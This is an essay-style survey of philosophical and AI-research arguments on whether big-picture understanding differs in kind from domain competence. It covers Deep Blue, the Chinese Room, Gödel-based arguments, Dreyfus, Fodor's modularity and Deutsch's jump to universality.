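# Is big-picture understanding different in kind from skill in a domain?

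## What is meant by big-picture understanding and by domain competence

Big-picture understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject, or of several subjects, relate to each other and which of them matter. Domain competence is reliable success at the tasks of one field, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. People who lose to a specialist or a machine at a task often say that they still understand the big picture. They may mean only that they have more of something the winner also has, or they may be making the stronger claim that the winner lacks something altogether and could not get it by becoming better at the task. Philosophers have debated versions of the stronger claim since the seventeenth century, and AI researchers debated it for much of the twentieth, using chess as their example.

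In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Any program that could do so would have general intelligence, and it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on a "total overview capacity", an ability to step outside the system one is working in and look at it from above. Hofstadter thought top-level chess would need that ability, and that a program that had it would not be limited to chess.

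The prediction failed. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. Kasparov recovered to win that match, but Deep Blue won a second one, over six games, in May 1997. Its moves were superb, but producing them was all it could do. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, observed that the program knew very little even about chess. It had no notion of a strategy or a gambit. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?", or tell that a bishop now on a black square would never stand on a white one, because bishops move only diagonally.

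Davis still thought Hofstadter was partly right. Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weakness and exploiting it. Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this has powers far beyond those of one who can't, even if a faster program cancels the advantage in chess. A faster program did so the next year, but players continued to pair themselves with programs, hoping that human overview would add something.

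Hofstadter drew a different lesson. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he told the New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* similarly compared the machine to a calculator, arguing that people need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind. But if we decide that a task doesn't need thought as soon as a machine masters it, no performance could ever count as evidence of thought. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate are better evidence, because they test for understanding separately from winning. They show that the highest competence in a field can exist without an overview of even that field. They don't settle what an overview consists of, or whether more of what Deep Blue had would have produced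 one.

### Three senses of the big picture

Hofstadter's imaginary program had several abilities at once, and people who talk about the big picture tend to run them together.

Big-picture understanding sometimes means an overview of a single subject, a sense of how its parts fit together. The bishop question is a small test of this. The rules of movement determine the answer, and Deep Blue's program contained those rules, but nothing in the program connected them to the question. On one account, such an overview is a mental model, an internal representation that preserves the relations among the parts of what it represents.

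People sometimes use "big-picture understanding" to mean breadth, the ability to apply knowledge from any subject to a problem. Kasparov's search for a chess computer's weak points, for example, presumably required him to think about machines as well as chess.

Sometimes people use "big-picture understanding" to mean judgment about which problems and aims matter. The imaginary program exercises this judgment when it refuses a game. Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, emphasized it when discussing Gato, a DeepMind system that could carry out about 600 tasks, including playing games, labelling images and operating a robot. Loukides wrote that a program that can play both chess and Go still cannot want to play one instead of the other, and that the capacity to refuse is as important to intelligence as the capacity to solve differential equations. This kind of judgment has a factual part and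 an evaluative part. Which lemma will help to prove a theorem is a factual question, while whether the theorem is worth a year of work depends on what one values. Skill at the factual part does not obviously bring the evaluative part with it.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A specialist may see the whole of a subject but have poor taste in problems, while a widely read amateur may borrow ideas from six fields without having an overview of any. So evidence that a machine or an expert lacks one ability is weak evidence about the others. Big-picture understanding also doesn't have to include everything. Rickles (2025), in *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that even humans face a hard limit on "jootsing", Hofstadter's word for jumping out of the system.

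### Competence and the universal instrument

Domain competence is defined by results, regardless of how they are achieved. Competence is robust if it survives changes in conditions, including unfamiliar cases. Deep Blue's competence was reliable but hardly robust. According to Davis, the program could not learn, so its engineers would have had to modify it to handle a new rule.

Whether producing results is enough to count as thinking is a separate question, and Hofstadter and McDermott drew opposite conclusions about it from the same comparison. Both compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter took this to show that one can play chess without deep thought. McDermott argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks is like denying that aircraft really fly. Hofstadter was treating thought as one way of getting a result, like flapping, and McDermott was treating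 it as the result, like flight. Much of the disagreement over machine understanding is about which of these views is right, and chess results can't settle it.

The classic statement of the contrast between competence and general thought is in René Descartes's *Discourse on the method* (1637). Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling them from real people. The first test was speech. A machine might utter words when touched in a certain place, and might even cry out that it was hurt, but it could not arrange its words to suit whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. The second test was range. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, because their organs need a particular arrangement for each action, whereas "reason is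 an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion". Descartes thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for any machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life.

Descartes argued that performing better than people at some tasks does not show that an animal has reason. Some animals show more skill than we do at certain things and none at all at others. If the skill came from reason, they would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. Their uneven skill therefore counts against their having reason. He compared them to a clock made of wheels and weights, which tells the time more exactly than a person can but understands nothing. Deep Blue closely fits this description, since it played chess better than people but had no skill at anything else.

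People's skills are uneven too. Loukides reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that general intelligence does not exist and that all humans are specialised to some extent, and adds a personal example of someone who may play chess and Go but not xiangqi, the Chinese form of chess. If uneven skill showed a lack of reason, people would lack it too. Descartes's contrast is most defensible as a claim about learning, since the chess player could presumably learn xiangqi and Deep Blue could not.

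The contrast also rested on the assumption that a machine needs new parts for each new kind of action. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) treats the *Discourse* as a forerunner of debates in AI, but builders of computers, working more than 300 years later, no longer had to accept that assumption. According to the encyclopedia article *Computing Machines*, Alan Turing devised a universal machine in 1936, which can execute any algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, written out for it. The parts stay the same and the program changes. Universality, in the broad sense, is the ability to compute or learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. An ordinary laptop, memory limits aside, can compute anything computable, yet nobody would say it has big-picture understanding. Turing's result therefore moves the question from the parts to the program, without refuting Descartes outright.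 The question becomes whether one program could cope with all the occurrences of life, including those its makers never foresaw.

Descartes's speech test has held up less well than his other test, though it may have looked like the safer of the two. Engineers train AI systems called language models to predict text, and usually train them further to follow instructions and reason. These models now reply appropriately to almost anything people type.

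### What would make the difference one of kind

In *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of an older chapter, the philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind while comparing humans with other animals. He says two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. A difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference of degree explains it, and radical if none does. Ice, water and steam differ only superficially, because differences in the motion of the same molecules explain why they behave differently. Adler admitted that he had no safe example of a radical difference in nature below the level of human beings.

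Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a superficial difference in kind. Suppose that *x* reaches a threshold on some graded property and *y* falls below it. If this explains why *x* has a further property *Q* and *y* does not, then *x* and *y* differ in kind with respect to *Q*, but only superficially.

Economos also thought Adler's categories were too easy to satisfy. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every physical object occupies a place that no other object does, so everything differs radically from everything else unless we restrict which properties count. The difference may also come from how we describe things. For example, a single molecule has no temperature because the concept applies only to collections of molecules.

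A stricter definition avoids most of this trouble. Under it, a difference is one of kind if no added amount of the lesser thing would remove it. The question about Deep Blue is then mainly whether more of what it had in 1997 would have made up for what it lacked. By this definition, three situations that people describe as differences in kind are unlike one another.

General thought might have its own mechanism, separate from those that recognise faces or pick chess moves. More practice at chess would not then produce general thought, although someone who knew how the mechanism worked might build one. Or new abilities might appear once some quantity passes a threshold, as ice appears when water gets cold enough. That is ultimately a difference of degree, however abrupt it looks. Universality could arise this way, since a system either has it or does not, but may acquire it through steady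 growth. The third possibility is a gap that no added knowledge, power or programming closes, and only this difference is radical in Adler's sense.

Such a gap would be hard to prove. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the text of a 1967 lecture, Adler (2007) proposed to settle the matter with a conversation test that Descartes had suggested and Turing had turned into a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Adler said that if interrogators could ever do no better than guess, this would show decisively that matter can think and that the human difference is superficial. Repeated failure would only make a radical difference more probable, since the next machine might succeed. He expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years. Economos called Adler's willingness to stake so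 much on an experiment "no small gift" to the view that mental processes are brain processes. Economos had other doubts about that view, but rejected Adler's objection that concepts are universal while everything physical is particular. By Adler's standard, the fluency of language models is strong evidence that the difference is superficial, but a critic who believes that a machine can converse without understanding will reject the standard.

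### Two questions and four positions

We can say that no added amount would close a gap only if we know what could be added. The three things that could be added are stored information, computation, and algorithms. Stored information is what a system knows or has on record. Computation is the number of steps it can carry out and the memory available for them. Algorithms are the procedures it follows, whether a programmer wrote them or the system learned them from data. In a language model, information and algorithms are hard to separate because training puts both into the same set of numbers.

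Stored information can partly replace search. McDermott put Deep Blue's search at 200 million move sequences a second, and supposed that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster would be using far more stored information and far less search. McDermott wrote that we call this insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the details and the right position "just occurs". If a computer did the same, we would watch it work through all 10,000 and call it blind. Any real explanation of intelligence will refer to small steps that are not themselves intelligent, so blind steps don't show that the whole process lacks intelligence. That seems right, but it only removes an objection to machine understanding and gives no reason to believe in it. The right mix of methods is also hard to predict. The economist and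 computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. The Spokesman-Review reported that Simon later admitted he had not understood that brute force, more than selective search, would bring machines level with people.

Suppose human beings have a special procedure for thinking about anything. Someone who believes that understanding is a matter of programming can accept this, because a special procedure is an algorithm and programming covers every algorithm. General thought could have its own mechanism and still be only programming. (The programming claim doesn't imply that anyone knows how to write or train a suitable program.) The original question therefore has two parts. The first is whether the difference between competence and the big picture is computational, that is, whether any combination of information, computation and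 algorithms would yield big-picture understanding. If some combination would, the second is whether general thought has its own mechanism or uses the mechanisms of ordinary competence on a larger scale.

There are four positions on these questions. Some philosophers hold that understanding is more than computation, so a machine could run any program and still understand nothing. John Searle, who told the New York Times in 1996 that human intelligence requires consciousness, is one of them. A second group accepts that thought is computation but holds that general thought has its own mechanism, which no collection of separate skills amounts to. A third holds that knowledge, computing power and programs are all there is, and that enough of them would produce big-picture understanding along with everything else. A fourth identifies understanding with well-organised knowledge, which people and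 machines can have to a greater or lesser degree. This group can agree that there is no further ingredient and still insist that a connected body of knowledge is very different from a set of unconnected facts.

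## The view that understanding is more than computation

Searle (1980) made the argument that made him famous in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, sixteen years before his remark that human intelligence requires consciousness. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program would understand things in the same sense as people do. He had no objection to weak AI, the claim that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

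### The Chinese Room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

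Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside hand him a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and for handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Even if the rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. He added that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German.

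The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument against strong AI in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Together they imply that strong AI is false. Searle argues that running the program isn't enough because a program deals only with the form of symbols, and form alone does not give them meaning.

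The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Some critics said that a subsystem inside him would understand Chinese. Searle thought they were assuming what they had to prove, since their only evidence was that he gave the right answers. He argued that by that standard his stomach might understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

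The philosopher David Cole gave a later version of the reply that is harder to answer. Suppose the people outside asked, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, then whoever understands is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance is no evidence that nobody does. This holds even if Searle memorises the rules, since a second mind could exist in his head without being his. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the related point that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does. These replies show that Searle's argument fails as a proof, but not that the room contains a second mind.

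Other critics agree that the room lacks understanding, but attribute this to its isolation from the world. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them, so perhaps a computer in a robot's body, with a camera and arms, could attach meanings to its symbols. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as yet more symbols. He would follow more rules and move the robot's legs without knowing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link to the world, not that every link is wrong. Searle also pointed out, correctly, that the robot reply concedes that information, computation and algorithms are not quite enough for understanding. Symbols would also need the right causal connections to things, which engineers could supply.

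Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He thought an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, but he left it to science to find out what those powers are. He compared a program that simulates understanding to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. But a program that simulates addition does produce a real sum. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the same question was at issue when Hofstadter and McDermott argued over flight.

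Searle's argument has no special connection with the big picture in any sense. If it is sound, a programmed computer fails to understand one story about a hamburger just as completely as it fails to understand economics. The argument would separate people from computers without separating general understanding from narrow skill. It therefore gives little support to someone who loses to a chess program and claims to see the big picture, since it implies that the program doesn't understand the details either.

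Searle's argument also does not predict any failure that an observer could detect, because he stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Language models that converse in Chinese and pass professional examinations are doing what he imagined. No AI result from 2025 or 2026 counts for or against his argument, although such results make his example less fanciful.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

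The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to find something that people can do and no program can. Both relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system has starting formulas, called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulas from them. A machine can check whether each step follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

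His proof constructs such a statement, G(F), for any given system F. G(F) amounts to the claim that F does not prove G(F). If F did prove G(F), it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G(F), which means that G(F) is true. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued from this that minds are not machines. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, with the statements it can produce as true corresponding to the system's theorems. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a formula it can never produce as true. Lucas held that we can see the formula is true by following Gödel's reasoning from outside the system, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind. An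 engineer can add the missing formula, but the improved machine will have a new one. Even a machine that adds such formulas endlessly does so by a finite rule, so Gödel's method applies to it as well. Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether any machine is the same as a mind, not which is superior, and that none is if each lacks something the mind has.

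The weak step is the claim that we can see that the formula is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To do better than F, we would have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms, but a system that captured all of our mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think that we could tell whether it was consistent by inspecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is "wide consensus" that arguments like Lucas's fail, and this standard objection goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960.

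Lucas had anticipated the objection. People do contradict themselves, but he regarded their contradictions as mistakes that they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent set of axioms implies every statement. He added that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think. That may be so, but we can assume we are consistent without knowing it, and a machine could also rely on its own consistency without having proved it.

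Penrose drew a more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not find truths by means of a "knowably sound algorithm", where a sound algorithm is one that yields only truths. Chalmers accepts this, but it leaves open the possibility that we use a sound algorithm and cannot tell that it is sound. Penrose tried to rule out that possibility with a further argument. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so F must be sound. Now add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. If I am F, then F′ is also sound, so its Gödel statement, G(F′), is true but F′ cannot prove it. Yet I have just worked out that G(F′) is true using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains, so I cannot be F.

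Chalmers thought this argument much better than Lucas's, and traced the fault to the premise that we know with certainty that we are sound. That premise leads to a contradiction when a reasoner considers a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Anyone who believed the sentence would believe something false, so a reasoner who is certain of being sound concludes that he or she does not believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoner now believes it after all. Any reasoner who is certain of being sound and can reason about his or her own beliefs reaches this contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Penrose's contradiction therefore gave him no good reason to reject the assumption that he was F.

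Penrose (1996) replied that mathematicians need only claim to be sound about statements that some particular computation never halts, and the paradoxical sentence is not of that kind. He showed that such limited self-trust is consistent by describing an imaginary believer that is always right about these statements and knows it. But he stipulated that the believer is right, so the example does not show that human mathematicians know themselves to be sound, even about these statements.

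Penrose admitted that a sound algorithm whose soundness no human could recognise was not "an entirely illogical possibility", but he found it far-fetched, partly because our ancestors had no use for an algorithm that could handle advanced set theory. He thought natural selection was more likely to have favoured a general ability to understand. That is plausible, but a general ability to learn could also be an algorithm.

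Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but recognised that his theorems alone did not prove it.

This argument concerns the overview of a single subject. Lucas's mathematician stands outside a set of rules and sees that they are trustworthy as a whole, which is close to what Hofstadter meant by stepping outside the system. Even if the argument worked, it would not separate general understanding from narrow skill, because a logician who knew only logic would still see that the Gödel formula of a machine that had mastered every field was true.

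The argument predicts only a very small failure. Lucas thought machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question on which they must fail "rather niggling, even trivial". So the AI proofs of famous theorems in 2026 do not contradict him. In principle, a machine could find any proof that exists in a standard formal system by searching through all possible proofs. The AI proofs do count against the view that finding difficult proofs in practice requires an insight no computer could have.

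### Relevance and engagement with the world

People who claim to see the big picture usually mean that they notice what matters, rather than anything about Gödel formulas. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began arguing in the 1960s that computers could not do this by following rules, and his *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) looks back on the dispute.

Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, thought that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real difficulty was picking out the facts relevant to a given situation, not storing them. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a program can determine which of its stored facts to update and which to leave alone when something in the world changes. Minsky proposed to give the program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts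 that normally matter there. But the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. For that it would need another description, listing the facts relevant to recognising parties, and then a way to determine when to use that one, and Dreyfus concluded that this regress had no end.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because experience has changed how a situation looks to them, so that whatever matters stands out. They do not start with meaningless facts and then look up their importance. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the marks on the blackboard, and if the room gets too warm, the teacher sees the windows as something to open. Dreyfus also gave the harder example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the decisive fact might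 be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A good bettor would recognise the importance of such a fact on meeting it, even though it was not on any list.

Putting a computer in a robot did not by itself solve the problem. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots at MIT that relied on their sensors instead of an internal description of the world. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a few features of their surroundings that Brooks had chosen in advance as relevant.

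Dreyfus's conclusion is weaker than Searle's in that it leaves open the possibility that some program would understand. He was interested in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's computer model of how a rabbit's brain learns which smells are significant. Dreyfus allowed that something like it might work for people if the program also modeled a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of this happening in the real world, but that is a judgment about what engineers can achieve.

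The best reply to Dreyfus is that the regress arises only for programs that look up relevance in explicit descriptions. Training on many examples changes how a neural network responds to each new input, so it doesn't have to search for the right description first. This resembles Dreyfus's own account of the teacher. The philosopher Andy Clark gave Searle a similar answer. He agreed that a program like Schank's knows nothing about restaurants, but denied that the same is true of neural networks.

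Dreyfus's argument concerns breadth and the factual part of judging what matters. Unlike the Chinese room argument and the argument from Gödel's theorem, it supports a gap between narrow skill and general understanding. A program can do very well where its designers have fixed what is relevant and fail where they haven't. Dreyfus thought that animals share the basic ability to respond to what is significant, so the gap does not set people apart from everything else.

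The argument also implies that systems without bodies and needs like ours should fail when nobody has decided beforehand what could matter. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that in 1965 Dreyfus argued against Simon's forecast about chess and another forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967. He was right about the timing, but computers have since fulfilled both forecasts. Chess and formal proof are poor tests of his view, since the rules limit what can be relevant. Language models are a better test. They have no bodies, yet they could easily explain why a jockey's quarrel might affect a bet, and by 2026 they could carry out long tasks in which nobody had listed the relevant facts. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a humanlike body to pick out what is relevant. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models get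 their sense of relevance from text by people who do have bodies. But that would mean a system can acquire this sense from enough of the right information, which Dreyfus doubted.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, of the University of Toronto, accepted that neural networks had overcome much of what defeated earlier programs, but thought something was still missing. In his Scientific American article *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished reckoning from judgment. A system reckons when it manipulates representations without understanding what they represent. Smith counted both rule-based programs and neural networks as reckoning systems. He thought that faster processors, more data and better algorithms would not bring such systems up to the human level, so he was asserting a difference in kind.

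Someone with judgment, in Smith's sense, can tell appearance from reality and defers to reality when the two conflict. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun. Because he is committed to there being one world in which everything has to fit, he would take the apparent impossibility as a sign of a mistake and try to correct it. Sometimes the mistake is in the categories he uses, and judgment includes replacing those that no longer fit. It also requires having something at stake and caring about the truth.

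drossbucket's blog review *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes a more technical example from Smith's book on the subject. You tell a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in its drive, but just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith says that it cannot even distinguish the particular stick you meant from "what is in the drive". But a person who was looking away would make the same mistake. The person might later notice an unfamiliar scratch on the stick, and a program could check its serial number. Smith could object that a serial number is only another description, which a different stick might also fit, but that is also true of the scratch. The example therefore does not identify anything that a program could not have.

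The reviewer's own complaint was that Smith's idea of "judgment" is vague. It begins as the ability to keep track of objects that are out of reach and ends as wisdom, even virtue, and the reviewer could not tell when Smith was describing a mechanism and when he was describing something he hoped for. David Chapman, in a comment on the review, guessed that Smith's main point was that we do not clearly understand what caring about the world would be, and that AI systems entirely lack it. If we do not understand what caring would be, it is hard to be confident that no program could ever do it.

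Smith's argument concerns both breadth and the judgment of what matters, including the evaluative part of that judgment. It also supports a distinction between general understanding and narrow skill. Reckoning may be enough for a task as long as the categories someone has chosen for it still fit, but deciding whether they fit takes judgment. This distinction does not simply separate people from machines, because Smith attributes judgment to humans "at their best", and his example of someone without it is a child who allows a catastrophe and protests, "But I did everything you said!" A specialist who kept applying a procedure after it had stopped making sense would lack judgment in the same way.

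On Smith's view, a reckoning system will accept impossible results or keep using a description that no longer fits. The evidence from AI is mixed. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, as Smith would expect. But they can also suggest that a leaping coffee cup was an illusion, and models that can run the code they write often use its failures to find and fix their mistakes. Smith might reply that they do this without caring whether they are right. If caring makes no difference to what a system does, his argument, like Searle's, yields no prediction here. But if caring makes people keep checking when nobody has asked them to and no reward depends on it, researchers can test whether AI systems do the same.

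## The view that general thought has a mechanism of its own

Even if a mind only computes, it might have a separate mechanism for general thought. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983).

### Modules and central thought

If a friend jabs a finger close to your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argued that much of perception is similarly isolated from what you know, although it involves far more processing than a reflex does. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor called a mechanism of this sort a module and compared it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module is fast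 partly because it has no access to the rest of what the person believes.

Central thought is slow and can draw on anything the person knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor held that it is isotropic, meaning that any belief can be relevant to any other. He also held that it is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends partly on features of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.

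A juror in a burglary trial, for example, hears a neighbour testify that she recognised the defendant's face by moonlight. The juror, an amateur astronomer, remembers that there was no moon that night. Astronomy has no obvious connection to burglary, but the juror can use this fact to discredit the testimony because thought is isotropic. The defence might answer all the other evidence by claiming that the laboratory mislabelled the fingerprints, a thief had the man's phone that evening, and a cousin who looks like him sold the jewellery. The juror might believe any one of these explanations, but together they make a far more complicated story than the prosecution's. The juror can discover this only by weighing the two stories as wholes, which is the Quinean part of the job.

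A module could not do what the juror does, because it lacks access to most of what the juror believes. Adding more modules would not help, since something would still have to weigh their outputs against everything else the juror believes. Central thought, in Fodor's sense, is therefore close to what people mean by seeing the big picture, which includes both breadth and a grasp of how things fit together.

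Fodor also doubted that any known kind of computation could do this. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes Fodor's main examples in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), a reply to Fodor's 2000 book. Computers, as Fodor understood them, respond to a symbol's parts and their arrangement, which stay the same wherever the symbol appears. But the importance of a belief changes with context. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you mean to sail to Chicago, but not if you mean to drive. A program could examine the thought alongside everything else you believe, but it would have to process an enormous database at every step. It could instead use a heuristic, a rule that works in a limited range of cases, such as following Jones's advice on whether to buy potato futures. But how far you should trust Jones about potatoes depends on as many of your other beliefs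 as whether you should buy the futures. Fodor had no solution, and advised researchers to leave the problem alone until "someone has a good idea".

Pinker complained that Fodor never made clear whether computers could not do this at all or just not as fast as humans. If Fodor meant the first, he belongs with Searle and Penrose. Fodor's 1985 summary fits the second, weaker claim better, since it describes thinking as computation in which "information flows every which way".

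Pinker's main reply was that a computer can respond to a whole belief system through many small local steps. In a constraint network, each unit stands for a proposition and holds a number for how likely it is to be true. Links raise the numbers of propositions that support each other and lower the numbers of those that conflict. The network adjusts itself until it settles, much as a soap film settles into the shape with the least area even though each molecule responds only to its neighbours. In the juror's case, "there was no moon" would lower the number for "she saw his face", which would lower the number for "he was there". The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the philosopher Richard Samuels's point that a system can have access to all its information without searching through all of it.

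Pinker also thought that Fodor overrated human reasoning by comparing it to science. Thousands of scientists, helped by journals and instruments, take centuries to connect distant facts. Peter Carruthers makes the same objection in *On Fodor's Problem*, adding that individual thought takes seconds or minutes and often has no outside support. Jurors often miss the relevant fact, and investors take advice from their brothers-in-law. These replies seriously weaken Fodor's case against computation. They do less to weaken his case against modules, which requires only that people sometimes use distant beliefs when considering a question, as they clearly do.

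Fodor expected general thought to be spread diffusely through the brain, with few specialised parts to study. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found specialised parts in six language models. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, they identified the 0.1% of the model's neurons (its simple processing units) that mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting the neurons that mattered for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The human brain has separate networks for the same four domains. GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds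 of reasoning from each other.

So a system can reason well in several domains without a single general-purpose reasoner. This is some evidence against a special mechanism for general thought. But specialised neurons may still receive information from the rest of the network, so they are not necessarily modules in Fodor's sense. Each task also belonged to a single domain. The juror had to use a fact about the moon to reassess a witness, and tasks that mix domains like this would test Fodor's claim better.

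### The jump to universality

Fodor described what general thought does but did not explain how anything becomes able to do it. The physicist David Deutsch proposed an explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch noticed that a system people improve step by step, for modest purposes, sometimes becomes able to do everything in its field. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, whereas ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. An alphabet can spell words that nobody has invented yet. The last improvement may be small, but it removes the limit on what the system can do. Deutsch called this a jump to universality.

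Deutsch thinks humans made such a jump in their ability to create explanations. A good explanation applies far beyond the observations that prompted it. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why London is cold in January, and it also implies that Sydney is warm then, which no one could have learned from London's weather records alone. According to Deutsch, a mind that can invent and criticise explanations at all can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. It may run short of time or memory, but tools can supply more of both. A chess program doesn't create explanations, and improving its chess doesn't bring it any closer to creating them.

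Deutsch accepted that the brain is a computer and that a program for creating explanations must exist, although he thought nobody yet knew how to write it. The gap between people and chess programs would then be superficial in Adler's sense, since people have passed a threshold that the programs have not. But it is hard to show that such a threshold exists. It is easy to prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but there is no comparable proof about explanations, partly because there is no agreed definition precise enough to use in one.

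Thane Ruthenis defended a similar view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. Ruthenis claimed that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and compared this to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. Ruthenis argued that people can form a concept of any structure that mathematics can describe, and can bundle its parts into a new concept, as when they think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. If a structure is too big to hold in mind, Ruthenis added, they can use pen and paper.

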